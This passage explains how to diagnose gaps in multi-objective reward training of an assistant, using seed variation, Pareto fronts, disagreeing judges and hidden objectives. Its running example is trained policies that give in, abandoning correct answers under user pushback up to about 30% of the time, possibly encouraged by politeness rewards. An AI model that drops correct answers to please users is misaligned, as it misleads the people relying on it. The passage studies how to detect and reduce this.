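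This follows the test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to image, language and medical models. In that test, if models with equal ordinary scores vary under stress, the training does not determine the behaviour. If they all get worse by a similar amount, the more likely cause is a mismatch between the training and the intended use. If every seed in the example gave in about 30% of the time, the developers should first look for something in the rewards, the prompts or the starting model that encourages giving in.

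Three seeds can easily miss a gap. If one run in ten develops a bad habit, there is a 73% chance that none of the three seeds will show it. In the example, 8 of the 15 policies give in at least 29% of the time. Even if the weights don't affect this behaviour, that result is consistent with anywhere from about 27% to 79% of future runs doing the same.

The front doesn't show the problem. Shuffling the last column would not change the share of undominated policies, the hypervolume or the number of policies meeting the thresholds, because these depend only on the four trained rewards. More policies or test prompts would make the measurements of those rewards more precise but would give no information about the missing attribute. Good coverage therefore can't rule out a gap when every plotted reward was also a training reward.

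The damage can also happen early. In a repeated run of the medical experiment, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A plot of only the scores on the kind of criteria used in training would have shown an improvement by the end.

When developers compare whole responses without a rubric, one judge may not be enough. In the same work, two judges compared the trained models with the untrained one. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The science comparison therefore couldn't establish whether training had helped.

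People's choices can also point to a missing objective. Shavarani and colleagues call an objective hidden if it matters to the person making the decision but the optimiser ignores it. A typical sign is that the person prefers a solution that is dominated on the measured objectives. They have the person rank several solutions, then test which of a list of candidate objectives best predicts the ranking. For an assistant, testers could rank policies without knowing their scores. If they preferred the one dominated policy in the example (seed 3 with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1) to the policy that dominates it, the developers would have reason to look for a missing attribute. The method can find only attributes on the list, and it tests them one at a time, so two that vary together are hard to separate.

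### What to change first

The developers should start with the politeness scorers, because merging them needs no new data and changes the meaning of every weight. They can average the two scores and keep a total weight of 2, which should not move the front if the scorers are copies of each other. If the front stays in place, they can lower the weight to 1, which is presumably what they intended.

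Merging the two politeness scorers will change the weight at which correctness outweighs brevity, but it will not resolve the conflict between them. The policies on either side of the empty middle are seeds 1 and 2 with equal weights. Their combined scores are equal when correctness has a weight of about 1.5 with both politeness scorers, or about 1.9 with one. Any tuning done before the merger would therefore need repeating.

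Next, they should add a reward for standing by correct answers. This will also shift the balance, so they can search for a better combination of correctness and brevity once the set of rewards is settled. If they must release an assistant before then and can accept long answers, seed 2 with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 is a reasonable choice, since it gives in only 14% of the time. They should confirm that figure in new conversations, because they used the old ones to choose the policy.

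The table is also consistent with a different diagnosis. Both politeness scorers might reward apologies, for example, and apologising might make some policies more likely to give in. The scorers would then agree because they share a flaw, and merging them would preserve it. The developers could test this by having people rate a few hundred responses for politeness, and by training three seeds without a politeness reward. If all three rarely gave in, that would be some evidence that the politeness rewards were at fault, but with so few seeds the result could still be luck.
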